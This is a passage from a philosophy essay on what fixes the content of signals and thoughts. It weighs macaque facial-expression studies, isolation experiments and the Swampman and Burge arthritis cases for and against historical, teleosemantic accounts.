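| A neutral face beside a bared-teeth, threat or scream face | 112 | They spent only 43% of their looking time on screams (p = 0.007), with no clear preference for or against the other expressions |
| A neutral face beside an avatar's threat face, at one of four intensities | 313 | The more intense the threat, the more they looked at it (p = 0.005) |
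| Five identical expressions in a row, then a different one | 73 | They looked at the last face 0.27 seconds longer than expected (p = 0.018) |

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers conventionally treat values below 0.05 as significant. These results show that the monkeys could tell some expressions apart, but not that they knew what the expressions meant. A monkey might look away from a scream because it finds the face unpleasant, without expecting anything to follow.

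O'Callaghan and colleagues then combined each monkey's results into a single score. They also had records of how some of the monkeys' mothers had behaved during the first twelve weeks. Monkeys whose mothers had groomed them more (p = 0.046) or cradled them more (p = 0.048) had higher scores. Whether mothers approached their infants more (p = 0.085) or restrained them more (p = 0.398) had no significant effect.

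Both significant results have p-values only just below 0.05. The estimated effect of grooming was 0.044 points per unit (standard error 0.021, 95% confidence interval about 0.001 to 0.087), so the true effect could be almost zero or about twice the estimate. A strict correction for testing four maternal behaviours would lower the threshold to 0.05/4 = 0.0125, and neither result would pass.

But these results are still some evidence of an effect. If none of the four behaviours had any effect, and the tests were independent, two or more p-values would fall below 0.05 only about 1.4% of the time. A second study could easily find the same effects or fail to find them.

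The maternal analysis also included fewer than 83 monkeys, because the oldest had no maternal records. Its degrees of freedom, about 22 to 32, suggest it covered a few dozen at most.

Even if the association is real, grooming and cradling may not have caused the higher scores. A mother who pays close attention to other monkeys might groom her infant more and also pass on genes that make it attentive to faces. O'Callaghan and colleagues suggest several other explanations. A mother who grooms and cradles her infant often has her face close to it, and macaque mothers smack their lips at their infants at such moments. Grooming might also keep an infant healthier and so more sociable, and an infant in its mother's arms might see more of her dealings with others. Macaque mothers look more at their sons' faces than at their daughters', but the sons in this study scored no higher, which fits badly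 with the idea that seeing the mother's face explains the higher scores.

Scores rose with age until about four or five years and then levelled off. We would expect this if monkeys learn about faces as they grow up, but also if the ability matures by itself or if young monkeys gradually become more interested in faces. The study compared monkeys of different ages and didn't follow the same ones over time. O'Callaghan and colleagues write that their results are evidence against the view that macaques perceive facial expressions innately. The results are weak evidence that experience makes some difference, but they can't rule out a large inborn contribution.

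Experiments that assign infants to different kinds of care provide better evidence about causes. O'Callaghan and colleagues describe one with monkeys raised in a nursery without their mothers. Infants that received controlled face-to-face interactions later spent more time looking at social images than at other images, and more time with their peers, while infants that received only physical handling did not. Touch alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, and differences in mothers' behaviour can't explain the result because no mothers were present. But the experiment measured interest in others, and a monkey could be interested in faces and still fail Miller's task.

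## What the isolated monkeys show about the content of facial signals

A monkey that spends its first year alone has never seen another monkey react to its face. If its grimaces and threats still mean something to other monkeys, that meaning can hardly come from its own experience. We can turn this into an argument for externalism about content:

1. The isolate never learned what its face tells other monkeys.
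2. Its face still tells them something.
3. So what its face tells them doesn't come from its own learning.
4. So it comes from the function that the expression inherited from earlier monkeys, or from the monkeys that now receive it.

Both sources in step 4 are outside the isolated monkey. If they are the only possible sources, the monkey's internal structure doesn't determine what its facial signals mean.

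### How well the steps hold up

Step 1 is true when an isolate first leaves its cage but less certain later. Miller's isolates had three years in which they could mix with other monkeys before he tested them. A monkey that threatens a companion a few times and sees it back away has learned something about its own face. The isolates had also learned that a warning meant a shock, and anything their faces revealed about the shock depended on that learning, although it wasn't about faces.

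The support for step 2 is mixed. Wild-born monkeys could make little use of the faces of Miller's isolates. Leonard's stumptail infants provide better support because their signals survived isolation, though their isolation was much shorter. The argument also needs the isolate's face to be a signal, not just a cue like the drone's hum, if it is to be about content.

Some isolated rhesus monkeys threatened strangers but didn't attack them, so their threats didn't make an attack any more likely. If a signal meant only what it made more likely, these threats wouldn't have meant that an attack was coming.

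Bonard (2023), in *Natural meaning, probabilistic meaning, and the interpretation of emotional signs*, describes an imaginary case with the same structure. Eagles have died out where some vervet monkeys live, but the nervous monkeys still give eagle calls when they see geese and other large birds. The chance of an eagle is now zero with or without the call. Yet all the monkeys run for cover when they hear it, including young ones that have never met an eagle. Bonard suggests that the call's inherited function could explain how they interpret it, whereas the correlations they have observed can't.

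The young vervets might have learned from the adults' panic, since real vervets' responses to calls depend on learning. Sackett's isolated infants are better evidence, because pictures of threats disturbed them even though they had no adults to copy. So a threat face can probably affect a monkey in roughly the right way even if neither the sender nor the viewer has learned what it means, provided that monkeys raised in isolation make normal-looking threat faces.

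Step 3 then follows for the sender, but the other monkeys have usually had years of practice at reading faces. Learning may also add to what a normal monkey's signals mean. A pigtailed macaque starts to give the bared-teeth display to a particular opponent after losing to it. An isolated monkey has no such history when it first gives the display, so it might mean only "I give way", while a normal adult's display could mean "I give way to you, as I always do".

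### Inherited function or inherited wiring?

Step 4 leaves out an internalist explanation. Besides its evolutionary history, an isolated monkey inherits facial muscles, the nerves that move them and much of the normal brain circuitry that controls them. An internalist can say that its grimace has a normal meaning because largely normal circuitry produces it. On this view, evolution built the circuitry but does not itself fix the meaning.

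Raising monkeys in isolation removes social learning but leaves their ancestry and most of their internal structure intact, so isolation experiments can't show which of the two matters to the content of facial signals. To find out, we would need to compare two animals with the same internal structure but different ancestry.

| Comparison | Ancestry | Social experience | Brain | Receivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
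| An isolate and a wild-born rhesus monkey | Same | Different | Partly different | Same |
| A rhesus monkey and a crested macaque | Different | Different | Different | Different |
| A rhesus monkey just before and just after it joins a group of crested macaques | Same | Same | Nearly the same | Different |
| What a test of ancestry needs | Different | Same | Same | Same |

The case in the last row is unlikely to occur in nature. Species with different ancestors do sometimes evolve similar traits, as when dolphins evolved a fish-like shape, but their brains never match cell for cell, so an internalist can attribute any difference in content to a difference in their brains. The vervet that became identical to a migrant through a freak mutation was an invented case of this kind, and philosophers have also invented duplicates with no history at all.

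Even with a perfectly matched pair of animals, behaviour wouldn't settle what fixes content. In the same surroundings, the two would make the same faces at the same moments, and recordings from their brains would match. But whether they were making the same mistakes depends on what fixes content, so a decisive comparison also needs some independent reason to call a particular display correct in one animal and mistaken in the other.

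### One display in several species

The nearest real comparison is between species of macaque. De Waal (2003), in *Darwin’s Legacy and the Study of Primate Visual Communication*, contrasts rhesus monkeys with the macaques of the Indonesian island of Sulawesi. Rhesus monkeys often give the display in response to a threat from a dominant animal, while in the Sulawesi species friendly contact tends to follow it. De Waal thinks researchers came to call the display a "fear grimace" because they know rhesus monkeys best.

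In *Social Tolerance in Wild Female Crested Macaques*, Duboscq, Micheletta and colleagues (2013) checked this on Sulawesi. They watched 36 adult females in two groups for 2,480 hours and noted what the two animals involved did within ten seconds of each silent bared-teeth display.

| What happened around the display | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly behaviour | 45% | 59% |
| Approaching or sitting nearby only | 36% | 29% |
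| Aggression | 9% | 13% |

The figures are medians across females, so they don't add up to 100%. Duboscq and colleagues also calculated whether each female directed the display mostly at higher-ranking or lower-ranking females. On their index, 0.5 means no preference, and the median was 0.5 in both groups. They concluded that the display is not a signal of submission in this species. The study covered only displays between females, but if the display signaled lower rank, females could hardly direct it at lower-ranking females as often as at higher-ranking ones.

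A teleosemanticist can explain the difference by recent selection. Suppose rhesus monkeys that saw the display benefited from holding off because the sender was going to give way, while crested macaques benefited from coming closer because the sender was friendly. The display would then have different contents in the two species, even though they inherited it from a common ancestor. De Waal compares such changes to the bird's wing and the human arm, which evolved from the same forelimb and now do different jobs.

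De Waal also describes a hypothesis about the display's origin. A baboon eating cactus draws back its lips to keep them off the spines. Early primates may have had a similar reflex, which natural selection later exaggerated into a signal to group members that might hurt them. The baboon's expression looks much like a grimace, but its function is to protect the lips, so on a teleosemantic theory it doesn't represent anything about rank.

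None of this refutes internalism, because the species' brains also differ. Silvere, Lamy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward neuroanatomical and cognitive foundations of macaque social tolerance grades*, compared post-mortem scans of 42 brains from 12 macaque species. The amygdala, a region involved in emotion and social behaviour, was larger in the most tolerant species than in the least tolerant ones up to about 19 years of age. It tended to grow with age in the least tolerant species and to shrink in tolerant ones. The sample is small, and the size of a region doesn't reveal what its states represent. Still, given these differences, we can't assume that a rhesus monkey and a crested macaque have the same brain structure behind the same facial expression.

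The faces also differ slightly between contexts. Fantoni and colleagues found that Tonkean macaques, another Sulawesi species, bare their teeth in peace, play and conflict. They sometimes lowered the skin between their eyebrows as they did so, but only during conflict. They stuck out their tongues during the open-mouthed version only in peaceful settings. According to *The Association Between the Bared-Teeth Display and Social Dominance in Captive Chimpanzees*, crested macaques chatter their teeth when they use the display in submission and wobble their jaws when they use it during copulation. So some of what looks like one vehicle with several contents may be several vehicles that human observers have trouble telling apart.

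Cross-fostering, in which infants of one species grow up with another, would come closer to a controlled comparison. Silvere and colleagues cite experiments in which it changed how monkeys behaved socially. But a monkey raised by another species also develops a different brain, so the comparison is most useful on the first day, before its brain has changed. A rhesus monkey that bares its teeth to submit might then find a crested macaque approaching to be friendly. Like the vervet that moved south, the rhesus monkey would have new receivers but the same brain and ancestors. The case therefore separates the role of receivers from that of ancestry and internal structure, but doesn't separate those two from each other.

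### One display in two settings

Pigtailed macaques allow a comparison of the same display in different contexts within one species, and even within one animal. Flack and de Waal recorded 403 silent bared-teeth displays in response to aggression or threats and 1,218 in peaceful encounters, such as when one monkey walked past another. They argue that a monkey has no reason to submit when nobody is threatening it, so the receiver of a peaceful display can work out that it concerns how the sender will behave in general. They think that during a fight the display could mean either that the sender will give way now or that it accepts a lower rank.

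If this is right, the receiver of a peaceful display should have less need to fight to check its rank, and the two monkeys should get on better. Flack and de Waal compared how each monkey interacted with three kinds of unrelated partner. The table gives the average frequency of these interactions per partner.

| Displays exchanged with the partner | Fights | Grooming | Being close together |
|---|---|---|---|
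| At least one peaceful display | 0.66 | 0.98 | 2.67 |
| Displays during conflict only | 1.52 | 0.35 | 2.76 |
| None | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.94 |

Partners that exchanged no displays fought about as little as those that exchanged peaceful ones, so grooming, rather than fighting, sets the peaceful signallers apart from both other groups. They groomed more than the conflict-only partners, and the last column shows that this was not just because they spent more time together. The evidence on making up after fights is weaker, because the difference became significant only after Flack and de Waal left out the young adult males, whose behaviour was erratic.

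These results make it likely that peaceful displays go with a settled relationship, but it is less clear that the display's meaning changes with the setting. It might always mean "I give way to you", and the setting might affect only how much the receiver learns from it. A monkey that is winning a fight can already see its opponent giving way. In a peaceful encounter there is nothing to give way over, so the receiver learns from the same display what to expect in the future.

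The direction of the displays fits this simpler account. *Multiple time-scales and the developmental dynamics of social systems* reports how one-sided they were, from 0% (both monkeys give the display equally often) to 100% (only one ever does). Peaceful displays were 99.7% one-sided, and displays in conflict were 96.6% one-sided. If the display in conflict meant only "I give way now", we might expect the usual winner to give it when it was losing. It hardly ever did, which suggests that the display concerns the relationship in both settings.

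On either account, the receiver can't get the whole message from the face alone. An internalist can still look for the rest in the sender's brain, and Flack and de Waal call for research on whether submission and subordination have different neural representations.

### What the face means and what the brain state means

That proposal shows that the argument from isolates leaves out a distinction between the content of the public signal and the content of the neural state behind it. The signal's content is what the display conveys to other monkeys when the signal works properly, while the neural state's content is what that state represents for the monkey in it. The two contents can differ, and they need not have the same source.

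On Millikan's theory, the grimace and the brain state behind it could differ in content because they have different consumers. The consumer of the grimace is the monkey that sees it, and that monkey needs the sender to give way. The brain state has other consumers, such as the mechanism that gets the sender's legs ready to run, and these may depend on there being danger nearby. So the face could mean "I will give way" while the state behind it means "danger here".

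The sender doesn't even need a thought about itself. Withrington points out in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication* that many signals are about a condition the sender doesn't recognise in itself. A male stickleback signals to females that he is ready to mate by dancing, but hormones can trigger the dance without the fish representing his readiness. Likewise, a monkey could signal that it accepts a lower rank without having any idea of rank.

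In Miller's experiments, the isolated monkeys avoided the shock when they had the bar themselves, so something in their brains was presumably about the shock, but their faces were of little use to other monkeys. Success rates when another monkey had the bar measure what the sender's face conveys, and are poor evidence about what its brain represents.

So even if every step of the argument from isolates were sound, it would show only that the public meaning of a facial expression depends on something outside the sender. Most internalists can accept that, as they can for the migrant vervet's bark, because their claim is about mental states, which the argument doesn't address.

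### An emotion, a next action or a demand

We also need to know what the public content is. For a rhesus monkey's grimace, the main candidates are an emotion ("I am afraid"), the sender's next action ("I will give way") and a demand on the receiver ("Don't attack me"). Which displays count as mistakes depends on which of these is the content.

| What happens | "I am afraid" | "I will give way" | "Don't attack me" |
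|---|---|---|---|
| A frightened monkey grimaces and moves off, and the other attacks it anyway | True | True | Disobeyed |
| A calm monkey grimaces and moves off, and the other leaves it alone | False | True | Obeyed |
| A frightened monkey grimaces and then bites the other, which had left it alone | True | False | Obeyed |

Scarantino (2018), in *Emotional Expressions as Speech Act Analogs*, describes the dispute behind these readings. The psychologist Paul Ekman held that facial expressions reveal emotions involuntarily. Alan Fridlund replied that selection would have eliminated involuntary expressions, since an animal that can't help showing fear gives its rivals an advantage. He argued that a display signals what the sender will do or what it would like the receiver to do. For example, he interprets what Ekman calls a fear face as a sign of readiness to submit or escape.

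Fridlund's argument is weaker for the grimace than for many other expressions. A weak monkey can gain by being easy to read, because showing that it is ready to give way may save it from a bite. Some evidence from Miller's laboratory also supports the emotion reading. Waller, Whitehouse and Micheletta write in *Rethinking primate facial expression* that the face that warned the receiver of a shock was the silent bared-teeth display. The sender was alone, with nobody to appease or give way to, so fear or the expectation of pain is the obvious cause.

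But fear is unlikely to explain all the peaceful displays of pigtailed macaques, or a crested macaque's display before grooming. Miller's isolated monkeys are also weak evidence against the idea that a face automatically reveals what an animal feels, because their heart rates responded normally while their faces were hard to read. The evidence is weak because a change in heart rate shows that an animal is aroused but not which emotion it has. Bonard, reviewing research on people, finds that such bodily changes don't even show whether the emotion is pleasant or unpleasant.

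There is some direct evidence that monkeys use faces to predict what will happen next. In *Macaques can predict social outcomes from facial expressions* (Waller, Whitehouse and Micheletta, 2016), a crested macaque watched videos of one monkey approaching another. The last frame showed the approaching monkey with a neutral face or one of three expressions, and the macaque then chose a picture of the likely outcome. It chose a friendly outcome most often after a bared-teeth face and an injury most often after a neutral one. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, it also chose friendly outcomes more often after threats and screams than after a neutral face. The researchers suggest that any signal makes a fight less likely, because signals let animals settle conflicts without one. That is plausible, but only one macaque completed the training, so the result might reflect that animal's own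 habits.

Scarantino thinks we needn't choose between these readings. Fear involves a tendency to avoid things, so a face that carries information about fear also carries information about what the animal will do, what it wants from others and what it has noticed. An expression can do several of the things that people do with sentences, which is why the readings are so hard to separate in practice. *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research* notes that rival theories of emotion, including Ekman's and Fridlund's, tend to agree that expressions forecast behaviour.

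However, information alone gives an expression far too many contents. Bonard points out that an eagle call makes it slightly more likely that the sky is green, because the caller has probably seen an eagle and would have been less likely to see one against a brown sky, but no monkey takes the call to mean that. Function is a good candidate for what distinguishes the content from everything else the signal makes more likely.

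The grimace's function suggests that it represents the sender's next action, giving way, rather than its fear. A dominant monkey that held off its attack benefited because the other monkey was going to give way, whatever that monkey felt. Fear matters only as one of the causes of senders giving way. On Millikan's theory, the grimace would also have the directive content "Don't attack me", since it is supposed to make the dominant monkey hold off.

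Withrington argues, like Neander, that Millikan's theory makes contents too specific. Climbing a tree helped past vervets only when the leopard was hungry or had cubs to feed, so on that theory the leopard call should mean "hungry leopard or leopard with cubs", which no biologist believes. He therefore also requires a signal's content to be one of the things that normally cause the sender to produce it. Applied to the grimace, this rules out the monkey's next action, because an action that hasn't happened yet can't cause a grimace. It allows "I am ready to give way", a present condition that can cause both the grimace and the retreat. This seems the best of the descriptive readings, because it keeps what the receiver needs to know and covers a monkey that was ready to give way but never had to.

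Whether the isolates' many threats were false signals depends on what a threat means. If it means "I am ready to attack" or "I am angry", the threats were probably false, because these animals were fearful. If it means "Keep away", the threats may have been appropriate, because a frightened monkey that has never met a stranger may well want the stranger to keep away.

### The isolate that cannot read faces

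Miller's isolates also failed as receivers of facial signals, which teleosemantics seems to explain easily. An isolate inherited a mechanism for reading faces, and reading faces is the mechanism's proper function because it helped the isolate's ancestors predict what other monkeys would do. The mechanism helped them only because they had grown up among other monkeys. The isolate had no such company while its brain was developing, so its mechanism, like a diseased heart, has a function it can't perform.

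This account explains why we call the isolated monkey impaired. A rabbit can't read a macaque's face either, but it isn't impaired, since none of its ancestors survived by reading macaque faces.

O'Callaghan and colleagues suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that poor face-reading in infants that get little care may be an adaptation to hard conditions rather than a failure. Such infants may be growing up in a harsh place, where attending to food and immediate danger could be more useful than learning to read a wide range of faces. The hypothesis can hardly apply to total isolation, since an infant macaque with no other monkeys around would have died long before it could pass on such a strategy.

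But a mechanism can have a function without producing any states that have content. When an isolate treats a sexual invitation as a threat, as Mirsky reported, the invitation probably sets off a brain state that normally guides retreat from threats, and a teleosemanticist can say that this state means "threat" and is false. An isolate that looks at a grimace and doesn't react, however, may have no state that is supposed to match the other monkey's readiness to give way, in which case it hasn't misrepresented anything.

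On a rival reading, an animal that can't recognise submission has no states about submission, whatever its ancestors could do. Withrington's view offers some support for this, although he is a teleosemanticist. He thinks theories of content should respect biologists' claims about what an animal can recognise, because biologists use them to explain what it does. We don't need to appeal to what Miller's isolates saw in the other monkey's face to explain what they did in front of the screen.

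The rival reading seems right about the isolate's states, and teleosemantics can agree if it assigns the function to the mechanism without assuming that the states exist. The two views disagree about a monkey with some ability to read faces. O'Callaghan and colleagues cite evidence that macaques with abusive mothers react more slowly to threatening faces, so face-reading comes in degrees. Someone who ties content to ability has to say how much ability is enough. They also face the disjunction problem again, since a monkey that often misreads a face could count as correctly representing some looser category.

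Neither view requires an isolate to understand its own facial expressions. If it grimaces at a dominant monkey and the dominant monkey doesn't attack, the grimace has served its function, even though the isolate might not understand the same expression on another monkey.

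## Swampman and the arthritis patient: the same insides in a different context

Experiments on monkeys can't provide pairs that match perfectly on the inside, but philosophers have imagined such pairs. Donald Davidson's Swampman is a perfect copy of a person but has no past. Tyler Burge's arthritis patient has an ordinary past, and Burge compares him with an internally identical man whose neighbours use the word "arthritis" differently.

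### A philosopher made by lightning

In *Knowing One's Own Mind*, Davidson (1987) imagines that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. Nobody notices a difference when the copy walks home, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, returns their greetings in English and appears to write philosophy articles.

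Davidson nevertheless thinks that Swampman has no thoughts and means nothing by the sounds he makes. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends because he has never met them, and he didn't learn the word "house" in a setting that could give it a meaning. Davidson ties content to a person's own dealings with the world, not to natural selection. He adds in a footnote that an accidental creature could come to think, but would need time to acquire the right causal history. In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan (1996) recalls describing a similar double in 1984. The double's lack of evolutionary history mattered more to her.

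A toad created by lightning shows why a historical theory has this result. Its prey detector would fire at a passing worm as usual. But on Millikan's theory, the content of that firing depends on what was true when such firing fed the toad's ancestors. This toad has no ancestors, so there is nothing the firing is supposed to match. The toad therefore makes no mistake if it snaps at a lead pellet, even though it will go hungry.

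In *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, Lalor (1998) states the general argument in two premises: a state has content only if there is a standard it can meet or fail to meet, and no such standard applies to a thing with no history. To illustrate the second, he imagines a man having a heart attack just as a swamp duplicate of him appears, also clutching its chest. Lalor argues that something has gone wrong with the man but not with the duplicate, because a heart without ancestors has no function.

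Many people think that a theory with this consequence must be false, since Swampman can discuss his plans with other people. Papineau (2022) defends the historical theory in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, but even he admits that it seems odd to deny that Swampman can represent the wetness of the water he is standing in. He is less sure that Swampman could represent Nelson's Column, which Swampman has never come across. Whatever gets Davidson home from the swamp also gets Swampman home, so the history of Davidson's states seems to add nothing to the explanation of how he gets there.

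Consciousness makes Swampman a harder problem for teleosemantics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers find it plausible that what someone experiences depends only on the present state of their body. If so, a tomato can look red to Swampman, and that experience seems to have content. A teleosemanticist has to reject one of these claims. Dretske denied that experience depends only on what is inside the person, while Neander and Papineau hold that a creature could be conscious without any states with content.

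There is also a moral objection, which Papineau credits in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001) to Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, a graduate student. If Swamppeople have no beliefs or plans, would it be all right to kill and eat them? Papineau first thought he could answer that they might still be conscious, but Sundt-Ohlsen pointed out that most people think cows are conscious and eat them anyway.

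### Is the intuition wrong, or beside the point?

Dretske tried to weaken the intuition about Swampman with an example about a car, which Ryder describes in *Teleosemantics and Swampman*. A whirlwind happens to assemble a molecule-for-molecule copy of Dretske's Toyota Tercel. Nobody designed the copy's fuel gauge to indicate how much petrol is in the tank, so Dretske thinks it doesn't represent the petrol level, and he expects us to judge Swampman the same way. But a fuel gauge, like a paper map, depends on its makers and readers for what it represents, and thoughts don't, so someone could accept the verdict about the gauge and reject the one about Swampman.

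Neander argues that we habitually infer a function from the appearance of design because, in nature, anything as intricately organised as an eye is the product of selection. In Swampman's case the appearance is misleading. This explains well why we want to say that his eyes are for seeing, but it is less convincing about his thoughts, since the argument from consciousness doesn't rely on an appearance of design.

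Millikan replies that a science can generalise about a group only if its members resemble each other for a reason. A student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one frog because frogs copy their genes from a common pool and similar pressures keep weeding out harmful mutations. Human psychology can generalise about people for the same reason. Davidson and Swampman also resemble each other for a reason, their identical structure, so we could learn from Swampman that Davidson speaks French with an accent. But Swampman resembles other people only because he happens to resemble Davidson, so Millikan concludes that human psychology does not apply to him.

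This shows that we would have no right to *expect* beliefs in something that had just formed in a swamp. Once we knew it was a duplicate of Davidson, though, we could predict what it would do by attributing his beliefs to it. Since those predictions would succeed, it isn't obvious that the beliefs we attributed would be unreal.

In 2001 Papineau argued that imaginary cases are irrelevant to teleosemantics, because he takes it to be a claim about which states play the role of beliefs in the actual world. Chemists discovered that the stuff in our rivers and taps is H₂O. If you were dying of thirst in an alien desert, you would happily drink another liquid that looked and tasted like water, but this wouldn't refute the chemists. Similarly, other states could play the role of beliefs in an imaginary world, and it would be wrong to eat Swamppeople because we care about the role. Papineau admits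 that large numbers of real Swamppeople would refute the theory. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, therefore tries to build a Swampman-style objection using only real organisms.

By 2022 Papineau had a bolder answer, partly because of an objection from Peter Schulte. Schulte objected that the molecular structure of water explains why it behaves as it does, but the selection history of a belief doesn't explain what the belief does now. The belief's physical make-up explains that, and Swampman's states have the same make-up. Papineau replies that the essence of a kind has to explain why certain properties keep occurring *together*, not how each member comes to have them. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have acute senses and can swoop, because selection shaped each of them to catch insects in the air. Systems that represent things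 have also evolved many times, and they share features such as the ability to recognise the same thing from different angles and to adjust their responses by learning. Papineau identifies representation with the history that explains this pattern, and concludes that Swampman "definitely wouldn't represent".

The same reasoning leads to a strange conclusion about the swallow. Papineau says that nothing can be an aerial insectivore unless selection shaped it to be one. A swallow made by lightning would therefore not be an aerial insectivore, even if it caught and ate flies in the air. History may explain why the properties go together without being necessary for having them. Papineau allows that it can be productive to analyse representation in terms of functions that don't depend on history.

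### What else could fix his thoughts?

Millikan has another argument against those who think Swampman has thoughts. If he does, something about him and his present surroundings must determine what they are about. Perhaps one of them is about Davidson's wife because she is the person who would trigger it. But suppose he once mistakes her sister Elise for her in the garden and never finds out. If his actual encounters determined what the thought was about, it would be partly about Elise, so we have to consider possible encounters as well.

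It is hard to say which possible encounters count. Swampman wouldn't recognise Davidson's wife in a good disguise, and he would take an Australian lookalike for her if the lookalike moved to Berkeley. A mechanical rabbit at Disneyland would make him think "rabbit". We might exclude such encounters as abnormal, but what is normal for a person depends on what that person has learned to do, and Swampman hasn't learned anything. Millikan, for example, can tell beeches from elms at some distance in reasonable light, but has more trouble telling elms from ash trees, because of how she learned to recognise trees.

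This is the farmer's problem with cows on dark nights again, and it is a better argument for history than the fuel gauges are. It isn't a proof, because Millikan is challenging others to supply a principle, and someone might. Bence Nanay has tried, by saying that a trait's function is whatever *would* contribute to the organism's fitness, which gives Swampman functions immediately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports heavy criticism of this account, and Shea's complaint that almost anything would help in some circumstances also applies to it.

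Ryder offers a compromise. He compares the brain to a machine that makes a scale model of whatever someone puts into it. If the machine makes a model from a hat, the model represents that hat. Swampman's brain contains a structure that matches Davidson's house, but the house played no part in producing it. The match is a fluke, but it is still accurate and he can use it to find his way around, so for practical purposes we can say that the structure is about the house. This "pragmatic" content doesn't settle what a structure is about when it fits two things equally well. If Davidson confuses elms with beeches, we can ask which trees shaped the state he is using, but this doesn't help with Swampman, because neither kind of tree shaped his.

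### How soon could learning help?

Davidson says only that Swampman needs time. On Shea's theory, he wouldn't need much. Papineau also thinks that selection among connections in a single brain can arguably produce functions. If so, Papineau's "definitely" may hold only for Swampman's first moments.

Millikan and Neander are much stricter. Lalor reports that they think learning can give states functions only if evolution has already given the learner suitable mechanisms. Swampman has no mechanisms that are *for* learning, so in their view he can only "replica-learn" and acquire "replica-beliefs". His descendants might have real beliefs. Lalor argues that natural selection would operate on a race of swampmen, because there would be a second generation only if the first generation's inner states had matched the world. But then a child could have beliefs even though the parent who taught the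 child everything had none.

The shorter wait seems more reasonable. Suppose Swampman burns his hand on a stove and from then on avoids glowing rings. The new connection in his brain persists because it has kept him from being burned, and this explanation has the same form as the one we give for hearts. Millikan could ask why avoiding burns counts as a success for Swampman rather than just something that happens to him. Shea would answer that it helps keep him alive.

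Lalor thinks a single act might be enough to give Swampman's states content. At the moment of duplication, Lalor was about to wave away a fly, so Swampman starts to wave too. He stops if there is no fly, but if there is one, he follows it with his eyes and keeps waving. Lalor claims that by then his states are about the fly, because contact with it keeps them going. But a drifting flake of ash might have kept him waving just as long, so it is unclear why the state would mean "fly" and not "fly or ash".

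Abram Demski, who writes about the theory of agents, proposes a more general version in his post *Teleosemantics!*. On this view, a symbol means what something has optimised it to reflect, whether or not evolution did the optimising. A map is therefore about a city, though the city isn't about the map, because people adjust the map to fit the city. His *Teleosemantics & Swampman* suggests that Swampman's own brain could do the optimising. Swampman's thoughts might mean nothing when they first appear, but his brain would soon begin to improve them as he looked around.

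That doesn't require ancestors, but it implies that Swampman's first thought, perhaps "Where am I?", means nothing, even though an identical thought a little later has a meaning. We also need to know why changes in his brain count as improvements in how well his thoughts fit the world, if nobody designed or selected the brain for that purpose.

Demski also considers dropping history and counting something as optimised if the hypothesis that it was optimised predicts its features well. Swampman then has thoughts immediately. But somewhere in the universe, gas particles will at some point drift into the shape "1+1=2", and Demski accepts that on this view the pattern means something. A commenter replies that we can rule out the gas by requiring a producer and a consumer with the right causal roles, which Swampman has and the gas lacks. The commenter concedes that this is close to internalism.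 The requirement also brings back Millikan's question about which causes count.

In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2022) argues that a representation's future, rather than its past, fixes its content. He begins with a dilemma for Dretske. Let N be an inner state and F the thing it comes to represent through learning. If N has to be a perfect sign of F during learning, so that P(F|N) = 1, its content is definite, but nobody could misrepresent anything while learning, and real learners often do. If a lower probability is enough, mistakes are possible, but a bird's state may then be a fairly good sign of houseflies, of prey and of small dark moving specks, and nothing determines which of them is its content.

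Buckner's solution uses the learner's ability to notice its own errors. A brain that learns by prediction compares what it expects with what it perceives, and revises itself when the two don't match. On his theory, a state is about whatever these revisions tend to make it track more reliably. The farmer who takes a cow for a horse expects a neigh but hears a moo, and over time cows set off his horse state less often. The state is therefore about horses, and he made a mistake when he applied it to the cow.

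On this theory, Swampman seems to have thoughts from the start, since he has Davidson's expectations and would revise them in the same way. The drawback is that content now depends on what hasn't happened yet. Buckner appeals to the most likely stable future, but if a second bolt of lightning is about to destroy Swampman, he has almost no future. The content of his thoughts also depends on where he would have gone, because in different surroundings he would have revised his expectations to fit different things. An animal that can't detect its errors has no content of this kind. Buckner allows that natural selection may give such animals a simpler kind, so his theory still leaves a role for history.

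### A patient with arthritis in his thigh

Swampman is hard to judge because we have no independent standard for saying when he is right. In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) describes a case where a doctor supplies one. A man has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, including that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles. He then tells his doctor he fears it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

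Burge next supposes that the man had lived in a community where doctors and dictionaries also applied "arthritis" to other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. His life is otherwise the same from birth until he speaks to his doctor. He has the same pains, hears the same words at the same times and goes through the same physical changes.

In the imagined community, nobody uses "arthritis" to mean arthritis, and the man knows no other word for it, so it is hard to see how he could have picked up the idea. The belief he expresses there must therefore be a different one.

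| | Actual community | Imagined community |
|---|---|---|
| What "arthritis" applies to | Inflammation of the joints | That and other rheumatoid ailments |
| The man's body, brain and sensations | The same | The same |
| What he believes when he says "I have arthritis in my thigh" | That he has arthritis there, which is false | That he has the wider ailment there, which is true |

Burge concludes that what a person thinks depends partly on their social environment. He adds that the patient could have died as soon as he spoke, so the difference in what he thinks can't come from anything the doctor says afterwards. A forward-looking theory would have to appeal to what the doctor *would* have said.

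Burge's case builds on one that Hilary Putnam published in 1975. Putnam imagined a distant planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different substance, which Davidson calls "twater". A woman on Earth and her physical double on Twin Earth each look at a glass and say "Here's a glass of water". The woman on Earth is talking about water and her double about twater, and both are right. If they had changed places without noticing, both would be wrong. Putnam's two women deal with different liquids, whereas Burge's two patients have the same ailments and only the way other people use the word "arthritis" is different.

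Davidson accepts Putnam's conclusion but doubts Burge's. He once thought that arthritis had to be caused by calcium deposits. Suppose that he and his friend Arthur, who knows better, both say that Carl has arthritis. Someone reporting this to a doctor trying to diagnose Carl would need to add that Davidson has an odd idea of what arthritis is. Davidson takes this to show that he and Arthur don't have quite the same belief. By the same reasoning, Burge's patient might have his own, wider idea of the illness in both communities and just be using the wrong word for it in one of them.

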